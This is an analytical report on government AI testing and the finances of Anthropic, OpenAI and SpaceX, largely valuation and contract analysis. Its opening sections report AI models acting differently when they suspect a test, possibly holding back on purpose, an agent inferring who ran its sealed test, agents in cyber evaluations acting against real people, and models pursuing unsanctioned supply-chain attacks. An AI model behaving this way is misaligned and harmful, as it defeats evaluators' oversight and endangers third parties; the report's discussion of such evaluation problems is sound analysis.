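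Still, the effect on a test could be large. A model might deceive users in 5 percent of real conversations but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 trial conversations, the testers will see about two deceptions and estimate the rate at 0.2 percent, when the true rate is 25 times higher. A test could also overstate bad behavior if a model acts recklessly because it assumes that no real person can get hurt.

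Anthropic's research suggests that such suspicions affect behavior. The company used tools that read a model's internal activity to check transcripts from its audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of them, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Without such an estimate, a government that reads the audit can't tell whether the model is safer or more dangerous in use than it appeared in testing.

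More realistic tests should help, but agents are good at working out where they are. The AI Security Institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment. Despite the researchers' precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

This problem affects hacking tests less than tests of honesty or obedience. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it thought it was being tested. But a model that fails might be holding back on purpose, so a good score is stronger evidence than a bad one. This is a drawback for buyers, who need the tests to be reliable when they find no danger.

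Realistic tests can also hurt people. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people and organizations. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and rethought how it designs its tests. By October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions take time, and some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

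### Whether the findings changed anything

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the Zero Energy result. The institute tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. The results became public roughly two weeks after the launch.

The test may have influenced the release in smaller ways. OpenAI could have drawn on the institute's runs when it rated the model "Critical" at launch. But it had independently reached a similar suspicion before it released the first Astra model, when it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" capability and had stepped up testing of its safeguards and security. Outside testers can still help in such a case, because a company's warning about its own product is easier to dismiss as marketing.

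Defenders got the clearest benefit. Constantin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now, which a bank or hospital can do whether or not OpenAI changes anything.

Neither December result had visibly changed a government purchase by the end of that week, but a few days is too soon to expect a change. The results will probably have little effect later, too. Officials who buy a chatbot for office work want to know whether it summarizes documents correctly, which a hacking score doesn't measure, and those who buy for a cyberwarfare unit may well see the same score as a reason to buy. GSA's new contract clause allows an agency to test a model and suspend its use, but the main provisions don't require anyone to look at the center's findings first.

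There is a similar gap in testing for the GOV.UK assistant. Wrong advice from Claude about a benefit could cost a jobseeker money, and neither of these studies measured that risk. A government can run some of the world's most demanding tests on a company's models without testing the service it is buying.

### Testing a supplier the government needs

A government that depends on a company, or hopes for its investment, has reasons to be lenient when testing the company's models. Without falsifying any results, officials could choose a narrower test, give the developer more time to fix a problem before publication, soften a summary, or leave an awkward finding unpublished.

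The institutes' official duties give some grounds for this worry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the tasks of the American center, which has been renamed. The center must look for risks such as AI help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but it must also protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure US dominance of international standards. A report that an American model is dangerous could help a foreign regulator argue for the kind of rule the center is supposed to resist.

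The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the UK lists the promotion of AI exports ("chips, data centers, and models") alongside closer work between the two countries' testing bodies. Even the testing is meant to "promote secure AI innovation." A government can reasonably want both safe models and exports, but the agreement doesn't specify what happens when a test result would cause an exporter to lose a sale.

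The British AI Security Institute's published work so far suggests that it is willing to embarrass its partners. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during the institute's own testing. Anthropic is a supplier to the department that published this examination.

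These findings are better evidence of the institute's independence than the Zero Energy result. A company may not mind a report that its model is extremely capable, but a model that attacks things nobody asked it to attack is much harder to sell. Published results don't show how many others the institute kept private, however, so they only rule out the crudest favoritism, which would be withholding every damaging result.

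The opposite argument is that buying models gives a government leverage over their developers. A British minister can't easily compel a company in San Francisco to hand over an unreleased model, but the company may cooperate if it wants the British government as a customer. An agency could also make testing a condition of sale.

The timing gives this argument only modest support. The British institute published the results of a pre-release test of Claude in November 2024, three months before the memorandum with Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to American tests in 2024, before the Pentagon's prototype agreements and the one-dollar subscriptions. They had other reasons to cooperate, such as free expert advice and a reputation for caution. Google and xAI signed with the American center only after they began selling to the government on a large scale, so sales may have mattered more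 to them. They may also have wanted to avoid being the only large developers outside the program.

### How voluntary American testing is

During 2026 the US government wanted more testing but kept calling the tests voluntary. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished a framework for evaluating advanced models. The framework covers the models' ability to hack and came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House did not release the document, disclose the measures it would use, or say when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It had still not released the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

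At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord was also voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Companies have reason to doubt that they could refuse government testing. In June, two of America's most capable models were offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A developer that saw this happen would probably accept an invitation to submit its next model for tests. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

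An informal license has the drawbacks of regulation without some of its protections. A published law would specify which models need testing and what a company can do if it disagrees with the result. Under an unpublished framework, a company that officials dislike can't show that they treated it more harshly than its competitors, and the public can't tell whether officials gave an easy test to a company they like. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related case for relying on verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith."

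Compulsory testing would fix only part of this. Congress could require developers to submit their models, but it would also have to decide who may publish the results and whether a bad result blocks a release or a government purchase. Evaluators would still need enough time with each model and tests that the model doesn't identify as tests.

Conner also asks whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. This may be the most important question for the UK, because its institute depends on early access to models built by American companies. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so the framework evidently hasn't ended all sharing. But the US government could still end the UK's access under rules that the public has not seen.

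## What the Pentagon dispute did to Anthropic's valuation

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, about two weeks before Hegseth excluded it from the Pentagon's supply chain. They valued it at $965 billion in May, and the company went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The exclusion didn't ruin Anthropic, but it may have cost shareholders a lot of money. Nobody knows what investors would have paid without the dispute.

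Economists call an event like this a natural experiment because it changes a company's circumstances without any researcher arranging it, and they can compare what happened before and after. The change was unusually abrupt, since Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business and the president's goodwill in a single afternoon. But it involves only one company, and much else happened to that company over the next nine months.

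### The valuations

Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at about $14 billion when it raised money in February. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that it had reached $47 billion by the May round, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. MediaPost also says run-rate revenue was doubling roughly every six weeks, but its figures imply closer to nine.

Anthropic went public on November 19 at $83 a share. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) puts its value at the debut at $1.5 trillion, while *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. The higher figure fits the opening trade better, because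 a rise from $83 to $111.50 turns $1.5 trillion into about $2 trillion, but $1.3 trillion into only about $1.75 trillion. The lower figure probably leaves out some shares, such as those promised to employees.

The November rows below use third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, because Anthropic had not published a newer run rate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts revenue for that quarter at $16.8 billion.

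| 2026 | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, funding round | $380 billion | $14 billion (run rate) | 27.1 |
| May, funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion (run rate) | 20.5 |
| November, at the $83 offer price | About $1.5 trillion | $67.2 billion (third quarter times four) | About 22 |
| November, at the $111.50 opening price | About $2 trillion | $67.2 billion (third quarter times four) | About 30 |

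The revenue figures are consistent. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which relies on press reports, gives $4.8 billion for the first quarter. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) gives $11.5 billion for a single quarter, evidently the second. That annualizes to $46 billion, which supports the $47 billion run rate in May. The three quarters total $33.1 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports $33.2 billion for the nine months.

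By May the valuation had risen to about 2.5 times its February level, but the multiple had fallen from 27 to 20.5. The May valuation includes the $65 billion that investors had just put in. Without that money, it was $900 billion, or 2.4 times the February figure.

At February's multiple, Anthropic would have been worth almost $1.28 trillion in May, $311 billion more than its actual valuation. The timing of the deals could explain the whole gap, even if the dispute had no effect. The February investors may have used an up-to-date revenue figure, while the May investors may have settled on a price four weeks before the announcement, when run-rate revenue was perhaps $35 billion. In that case, the May investors paid 27.6 times revenue, slightly more than in February. When revenue doubles every nine weeks, a multiple calculated from two announcements is too imprecise to show any effect that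 isn't very large.

Moadel (2026) reports in *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* that by December 8 Anthropic's shares had gained 20 percent from their first closing price, while Nvidia and Oracle fell. Moadel also puts the company's market value near $905 billion, which is hard to believe. Anthropic would be worth $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, so a value of $905 billion implies a price of about $50. For the shares to be at that price after a 20 percent gain, they would have had to lose more than half their opening price on the first day. The $905 billion figure probably counts only some of Anthropic's several classes of stock.

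Even the trading price depends on a small part of the company. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), only about 5 percent of $1.5 trillion. Insiders usually can't sell for some months after an offering, and Moadel warns that this "lockup" will end soon. The price could drop then for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon.

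### What the contract was worth

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most an average of $100 million a year. At 27 times revenue, that would account for $2.7 billion of the February valuation, or 0.7 percent. The percentage would be the same at any multiple applied equally to all revenue, because $100 million was 0.7 percent of Anthropic's $14 billion in revenue. By May, $100 million was 0.2 percent of run-rate revenue.

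These are upper limits. The only commitment in the public record of the agreement is about $2 million, or $1 million a year. That annual amount would account for $27 million of the February valuation, or less than 0.01%.

The agreement was a prototype, and the Pentagon might have spent far more later, but Anthropic's other business was also expected to grow. PitchBook (2026) estimated that the $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. If the Pentagon had been spending $2 billion a year on Claude by then, 20 times the maximum annual average under the 2025 agreement, it would have supplied about half a percent of that revenue.

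The lost contract was therefore too small to matter much to investors. If the dispute affected Anthropic's valuation, it must have done so mainly through its effect on other customers or through fear of what the government might do next.

### Why the valuations can't isolate the dispute

If the dispute lowered Anthropic's value by a tenth by May, investors would have valued the company at $1.07 trillion without it, instead of $965 billion. Both figures are far above February's $380 billion. To detect a loss of this size, an economist would need to compare Anthropic with a company that had the same models and customers but no dispute with Hegseth.

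OpenAI is the closest comparison, but a poor one. It took the Pentagon's classified work on the day Anthropic lost it, yet Fortune (2026) wrote in June that private buyers reportedly wanted OpenAI's shares less than Anthropic's, for which competition was "rabid." This is some evidence that the Pentagon's favor wasn't investors' top priority. But Fortune also mentions reports that OpenAI had weaker finances, which would explain the difference even if the Pentagon's decision had no effect.

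The February price is also an imperfect baseline. Newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, so investors may already have allowed for some trouble, though they probably didn't expect the government to call an American company a supply chain risk.

The "after" prices reflect weaker measures than the government announced, because Judge Lin blocked most of them on March 26, two months before the May round. When investors valued Anthropic in May, it had lost the Pentagon as a customer but kept its civilian agencies, and its customers could mostly ignore Hegseth's post.

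The dispute may even have helped sales. The boycott of OpenAI in March helped push Claude to first place in the App Store, and some of the new users presumably bought subscriptions. But more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from enterprise clients, according to MediaPost, so new consumer subscriptions can't explain much of the growth.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, economists can use a better method. They can compare its share price just before and just after a piece of news, and subtract the change in similar companies' shares. For example, the full D.C. Circuit has yet to decide whether to rehear the case. If the court refused, and Anthropic's shares fell 3 percent that day while those of other AI companies fell 1 percent, the refusal would appear to have cost Anthropic about 2 percent of its value, or $30 billion if it were worth $1.5 trillion. This method would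 miss any damage that investors had already expected, because the share price would already reflect it.

### The losses Anthropic described in court

Anthropic estimated the damage in sworn declarations to the court in California. In March its finance chief, Krishna Rao, projected that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars.

The range was wide because the result depended on how broadly customers interpreted those actions. A defense contractor might stop using Claude in its military products only, or ban it from every office, in which case Anthropic would lose the whole account.

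Anthropic later estimated its losses if all the measures stood and it could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in August that the company expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Anthropic also expected its total 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars."

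The company also described losses that had already happened:

- Three deals worth more than $180 million in total fell apart when they were close to signing.
- Three customers that were government contractors ended their contracts, in some cases because officials told them to.
- A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute.
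- Some customers asked for shorter or smaller contracts, and potential partners wanted the right to cancel at will.
- More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

The three failed deals alone were worth about 90 times what the Pentagon had visibly committed to its agreement. Anthropic therefore probably lost more money from customers who were frightened away than from losing the Pentagon's business, at least in the first weeks.

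Anthropic had good reason to make the damage sound severe. To get an injunction, a company has to show that it will probably suffer harm a court can't repair later, and Anthropic made these statements to meet that test. It also chose which customers to mention. But its executives made the declarations under oath, and several of the losses were specific enough for the government to check. Lin wrote that neither side disputed that defense contractors had begun reassessing their reliance on Claude.

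The loss Rao estimated is small compared with Anthropic's later revenue, though that does not refute the estimate. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, Anthropic will take in $50 billion in 2026. A $3 billion loss would have equaled a fifth of its run-rate revenue in February but is only 6 percent of $50 billion, so Anthropic could have lost that much without outsiders being able to tell. Rao was also describing what would happen if the measures remained in force, and the injunction stopped most of them within a month.

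Anthropic gained large customers overall. MediaPost reported around the start of June that more than 1,000 companies were spending over $1 million a year on Claude. By October the number was nearly 2,000, according to Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*. The worried callers may have stayed, or new customers may have more than replaced those who left.

Anthropic could have lost more than Rao's range. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply it with computing power. All three do business with the Pentagon, so Hegseth's post, taken literally, barred them from dealing with Anthropic. If they had complied, Anthropic would have lost a sales channel worth about $8 billion in six months, along with much of the computing power it needed to serve its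 other customers.

The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to order this, which is probably why investors didn't panic. But even a small chance of such a ban would matter more than the contract. If investors in May saw a 2 percent chance of a ban that would halve Anthropic's value, that risk would have reduced the valuation by about 1 percent, or nearly $10 billion. The Pentagon agreement would have added about $2 billion at May's multiple, even if the military had spent up to the ceiling.

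### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe the dispute again, this time for prospective investors, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed publicly on October 26. Government contracts reportedly brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue, which would be less than about $330 million of the $33.2 billion it earned in nine months.

This share may understate how much the government uses Claude, since an accountant could reasonably classify sales through Palantir or Amazon differently. But the true share would have to be many times higher for government sales to be important to a company of this size. Fried reports that Anthropic also disclosed that 5 to 7 percent of its nine-month revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policies or terms of service, which appears to be at least five times what it earned from governments.

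Anthropic nevertheless warned investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the president's order and the Pentagon's designation, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company added that officials could change their view of it or its technology, which is a special risk of selling to government agencies.

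*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a further warning that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay buying, decide against it, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic had reported these same reactions to the court in the spring, but the S-1 presents them as things that might happen.

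Neither document is a neutral estimate. A company lists risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't sue it for hiding them, and it has little reason to leave any out. Anthropic spent about 94 of roughly 300 pages on risks, by Nolan's count, including the possibility that advanced AI destroys humanity. Listing the dispute shows that Anthropic's lawyers took it seriously, but not how much money they expected it to cost.

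The low revenue share is more informative, because a false number could lead to a lawsuit and a company about to sell shares gains little by understating a line of business. The low share also supports the arithmetic on the contract. Together with the warnings, it suggests that Anthropic's exposure to the government depends very little on what the government buys.

### The June export restrictions

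A separate action in June showed how large that exposure could be. The Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, including those in the United States, to make sure it complied, according to Reuters' account of the prospectus. Commerce later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models after 18 days offline.

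An export rule can also affect American customers, because people reach a hosted model over the internet and Anthropic can't easily establish where each user is or who that user works for. A bank in New York may have programmers in India who share its account. US export law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. Anthropic switched the models off, probably because checking every user would have taken far longer.

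The cost of those 18 days is not public, but it could easily have exceeded the value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic took in about $126 million a day in the second quarter, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. If the two models normally brought in 40 percent of that, and half of their users switched to older Claude models, Anthropic would have lost about $450 million, more than twice the agreement's two-year ceiling.

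David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) during the shutdown that "heck yeah there's regulatory risk" in companies like Anthropic. He thought investors should have expected the government to intervene once developers built something powerful enough to frighten people. He predicted that the two sides would make up within 48 hours, which was too optimistic, and then quarrel again six weeks later. He also worried that foreign customers would turn to suppliers in their own countries, a loss that could continue long after the models came back.

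A different department imposed the export restrictions, under different powers, and Anthropic does not appear to have blamed them on its dispute with the Pentagon. But they complicate the natural experiment, because investors who bought in November knew about both events, and the November price doesn't show how they judged each one separately. Some of the harm from the shutdown should be counted as an effect of the Pentagon dispute if the dispute made officials quicker to act against Anthropic in June, but not if they would have restricted the same models from any developer.

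Anthropic announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Anthropic, 2026). That same month, the government took the company's best products off the market. The offering still went ahead five months later, at a much higher valuation than in May, which suggests that investors treated the shutdown as temporary.

### What investors were arguing about

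In the spring, some investors asked Anthropic about the government's measures, but by the time of the offering, the published arguments were mostly about computing costs and competition.

Tomasz Tunguz of the venture capital firm Theory Ventures, whom Fried quotes, thought Anthropic's fast growth, high margins and operating profit supported a very high valuation. His case against it was that Anthropic had promised to pay $637 billion for computing under contracts it couldn't cancel, while its customers could leave. Other totals for these commitments range from PYMNTS's $518 billion in September to EconoTimes' $900.9 billion in November. Anthropic may have signed more deals in between, which would explain part of the difference. Some of the money goes to SpaceX, whose AI division competes with Anthropic. Cirrone and Chu write that the record sum Anthropic raised in November would cover its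 computing costs for one year.

Small changes in the cost of serving customers affect Anthropic's valuation much more than the Pentagon agreement does. PitchBook calculated that the $965 billion valuation assumed a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40 to 50 percent. If the margin fell below 35 percent, Anthropic's fair value would drop by 70 to 81 percent, or roughly $700 billion. At its ceiling, the Pentagon agreement was worth less than a three-hundredth of that.

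Traders also reacted more to slowing revenue growth than to the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as a company's future value, that this news cut Anthropic's expected valuation by about 4 percent. He blames the slowdown on unpopular models, stronger competition from OpenAI and perhaps the summer season, and doesn't list the dispute as a cause.

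An investor who thought the use restrictions were bad for business would also have had trouble getting them changed. Anthropic disclosed in the Form S-1 that its seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders can sell their stock but can't vote the founders out for turning down a defense contract. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated mission and the people it affects against shareholders' profits.

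Investors could still put pressure on Anthropic by refusing to fund it, and in 2025 that might have worked. The company lost more than $8 billion on its operations that year on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, PYMNTS reports, so it depended on new investment. But when Amodei refused Hegseth's terms in February 2026, Anthropic had just raised money. By the end of June it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and its operations had brought in more cash than they used over the first half of the year.

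## Government money in the finances of OpenAI and SpaceX

Government contracts brought Anthropic less than 1 percent of its revenue. OpenAI and SpaceX have larger financial ties to governments. OpenAI is raising billions of dollars from investors in the United Arab Emirates, where it also wants to obtain more computing power. SpaceX, which owns xAI, earned about a fifth of its 2025 revenue from US agencies, mostly for rockets and satellites.

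### OpenAI's unfinished funding round

OpenAI completed its last funding round in March 2026, raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it sought up to $30 billion more at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion in October after some investors objected. OpenAI then cut the maximum it would raise to $20 billion, and had reportedly secured about $11 billion of that by early November (*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, 2026).

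The round was still open on December 1, so $1.25 trillion is the valuation OpenAI is seeking. Reports conflict on whether that figure includes the new money, but on a $20 billion round the difference is less than 2 percent.

OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, five times its June 2025 level. The asking price is 25 times that figure. But the run rate hadn't grown in two months, and the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's plan, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At 20 times revenue, the same price would require a run rate of $62.5 billion.

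OpenAI also spends far more than it earns. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend a total of about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that is $120 billion a year, more than twice its current run rate. At that pace, the $20 billion it now wants would pay for two months of computing.

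OpenAI could raise more by selling shares to the public. It filed a confidential draft prospectus in June, a week after Anthropic announced its own (The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026)). In September Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public," and the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until then it depends on private investors, and some of its most loyal ones are investing less.

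### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI began seeking government partners for its expansion well before this round. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a program that offers governments help building data centers in their countries, a version of ChatGPT adapted to local needs, and support for local startups. In return, OpenAI wanted partner countries to invest in Stargate, its worldwide data-center project.

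The first deal under the program, with the United Arab Emirates, was mostly about infrastructure. G42, an Emirati technology company, agreed to build a data-center cluster in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The Emirates supplies the site and much of the capital, and in return gets a large computing industry it could not have built without American chips. OpenAI also promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide.

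The US government also has influence over this deal because the chips need export licenses. The United Arab Emirates promised the US government that it would also finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those it has at home. OpenAI therefore needs the goodwill of American officials to expand abroad, even if the government stops buying ChatGPT accounts.

Estonia's deal is older and much smaller. In February 2025, before the program had a name, OpenAI and the Estonian government agreed to give secondary school students and teachers ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, starting with tenth and eleventh graders that September. The state and private donors share the cost of the wider national program, called AI Leap, which also trains teachers. The agreement doesn't include an OpenAI data center in Estonia. It gives Estonia access to ChatGPT Edu and some influence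 over how OpenAI adapts it for teenagers, and OpenAI gains young users who learn to study with its product.

Estonia is an OpenAI customer, but a country of 1.4 million people can't add much to $50 billion in revenue. The Emirates, by contrast, can pay for buildings and chips that OpenAI would otherwise have to finance itself. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the UK in July 2025 commits neither side to anything on that scale.

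### An investor that also supplies computing

An Emirati group has also promised several billion dollars to OpenAI's pre-IPO funding round and will probably be the round's largest investor, according to 金融界's *OpenAI下调IPO前融资目标 估值降至1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the New York Times' DealBook. The group includes MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that the state-owned fund Mubadala founded with G42. MGX first invested in OpenAI in 2024 and was one of the original backers of Stargate.

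Other investors have become more cautious. The Japanese company SoftBank has put about $65 billion into OpenAI, including $30 billion in March. 金融界 reports that it was discussing only a few hundred million dollars this time, as was the investment firm Coatue. A few billion dollars from Abu Dhabi matters much more in this round, which has shrunk to $20 billion, than it would have in March.

While it raises this money, OpenAI is negotiating for more computing capacity from the Emirates, according to a CNBC source cited by Dina. If, hypothetically, the Emirati group invested $5 billion and OpenAI then agreed to pay Emirati data centers $2 billion a year, OpenAI would have paid back the full amount after two and a half years, and the investors would still own their shares. This wouldn't be improper, because OpenAI would have received computing it needed anyway. But an outsider who saw only the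 investment would overestimate how much new money OpenAI had to spend.

The same people can also influence both sides of such a bargain. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser, has chaired both G42 and MGX. If OpenAI wanted to restrict how Emirati agencies used its models, it would be dealing with a government that had helped fund it and housed some of its computers.

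This doesn't give the Emirates control, since $5 billion buys only 0.4 percent of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Emirates' influence would come from OpenAI's need to raise money again and to keep the data centers running. There is no public evidence that the Emirates has asked OpenAI to change its models or policies. But the investment agreements and the terms on which Emirati agencies use ChatGPT are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the investment came with conditions or how much the state pays as a customer.

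### The "backstop" remark

At a Wall Street Journal event in November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that banks, private investors and perhaps the US government could together finance OpenAI's chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop," or guarantee, that would make borrowing cheaper.

With a government guarantee, taxpayers would repay lenders if the borrower couldn't, so lenders would accept lower interest. If OpenAI or a partner borrowed $100 billion at 6 percent instead of 9 percent, it would save $3 billion a year. That is 30 times the average yearly amount the Pentagon would have paid under its 2025 agreement with OpenAI if spending had reached the ceiling. The government might never spend anything on the guarantee, but if AI revenue fell short of expectations, it could owe tens of billions of dollars when other technology companies were also in trouble.

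The remark drew immediate criticism, and Friar withdrew it within hours. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point." David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that governments should not rescue companies that make bad bets. He added that the company had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a different matter.

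The retraction covered guarantees, but not all public support. In a letter to the White House about a week before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, server makers and parts for the electrical grid. On $10 billion of qualifying investment, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion to whoever owned the equipment. It would be easier to defend than a guarantee because it would also go to OpenAI's competitors and investors would still bear the loss if a data center failed. But it would cost taxpayers far more than the government spends on ChatGPT.

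This episode is some of the best evidence that financial pressure affects what OpenAI wants from governments. It doesn't show that the company softened its terms for the Pentagon in exchange for help. But OpenAI signed its classified agreement less than four months later, while it was raising $122 billion. A company raising that much money has reason to avoid conflict with the government that sets its taxes and licenses its partners' chips.

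### SpaceX's three businesses

SpaceX had federal customers long before it acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Its prospectus for the public share sale in June therefore covers rocket, satellite internet, social network and AI businesses. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports results for 2025 as if these businesses had been one company all year.

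| Business, 2025 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets and spacecraft | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion loss | $3.8 billion |
| Starlink and other satellite services | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion profit | $4.2 billion |
| AI, including Grok and X | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion loss | $12.7 billion |
| Total | $18.7 billion | $2.6 billion loss | $20.7 billion |

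The US government accounted for 20.9 percent of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or about $3.9 billion, and no other customer exceeded 10 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). The government's share was down from 25.2 percent in 2023. Revenue from the government still grew by almost half over those two years, from about $2.6 billion, but revenue from Starlink's other customers grew faster.

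Most of this money must come from space work. SpaceX launched 11 of the government's 12 medium and heavy national security missions in 2025, and all five of NASA's crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station. It also sells Starshield, a secure satellite network for military uses such as tracking targets and detecting missile launches. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* notes that the government's share of revenue would be higher without xAI and X. If agencies bought nothing from the AI business, they supplied about 25 percent of the revenue of the company's other two businesses.

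Advertisements on X brought in $1.8 billion of the revenue of SpaceX's AI business, and subscriptions to Grok and X, data licensing and other AI services brought in the remaining $1.4 billion. SpaceX doesn't separate government customers in that breakdown. In 2025 the Pentagon apparently committed about $2 million to xAI over two years, which would be 0.03 percent of the AI business's revenue a year. The 42 cents per civilian agency adds almost nothing.

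Government payments for rocket contracts may help fund Grok a little, since SpaceX can spend cash from one business on another. But SpaceX's operations brought in only $6.8 billion in cash in 2025, and it spent three times that on equipment and buildings. Investors and lenders more than covered the gap, providing a net $26.4 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX's capital spending on its AI business alone was $15.8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), four times what the government had paid the company in all of 2025.

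Government revenue can't explain much of SpaceX's valuation either. The company was aiming for $1.75 trillion when it went public, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, or 94 times its 2025 revenue. Even at a generous 10 times revenue, the government's $3.9 billion would account for $39 billion, about 2 percent of the total. SpaceX told investors that AI made up $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion in yearly sales it could someday compete for, so those who believed even a little of that were investing mainly in AI.

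### The risks SpaceX disclosed

SpaceX's warnings about government work are longer and more specific than Anthropic's, as expected, since it has much more of that work. Agencies can end a contract early for their own convenience, cut its scope or bar SpaceX from new ones, and Congress approves most of the money a year at a time. SpaceX also warned that its relations with agencies could depend on which party holds the White House or Congress.

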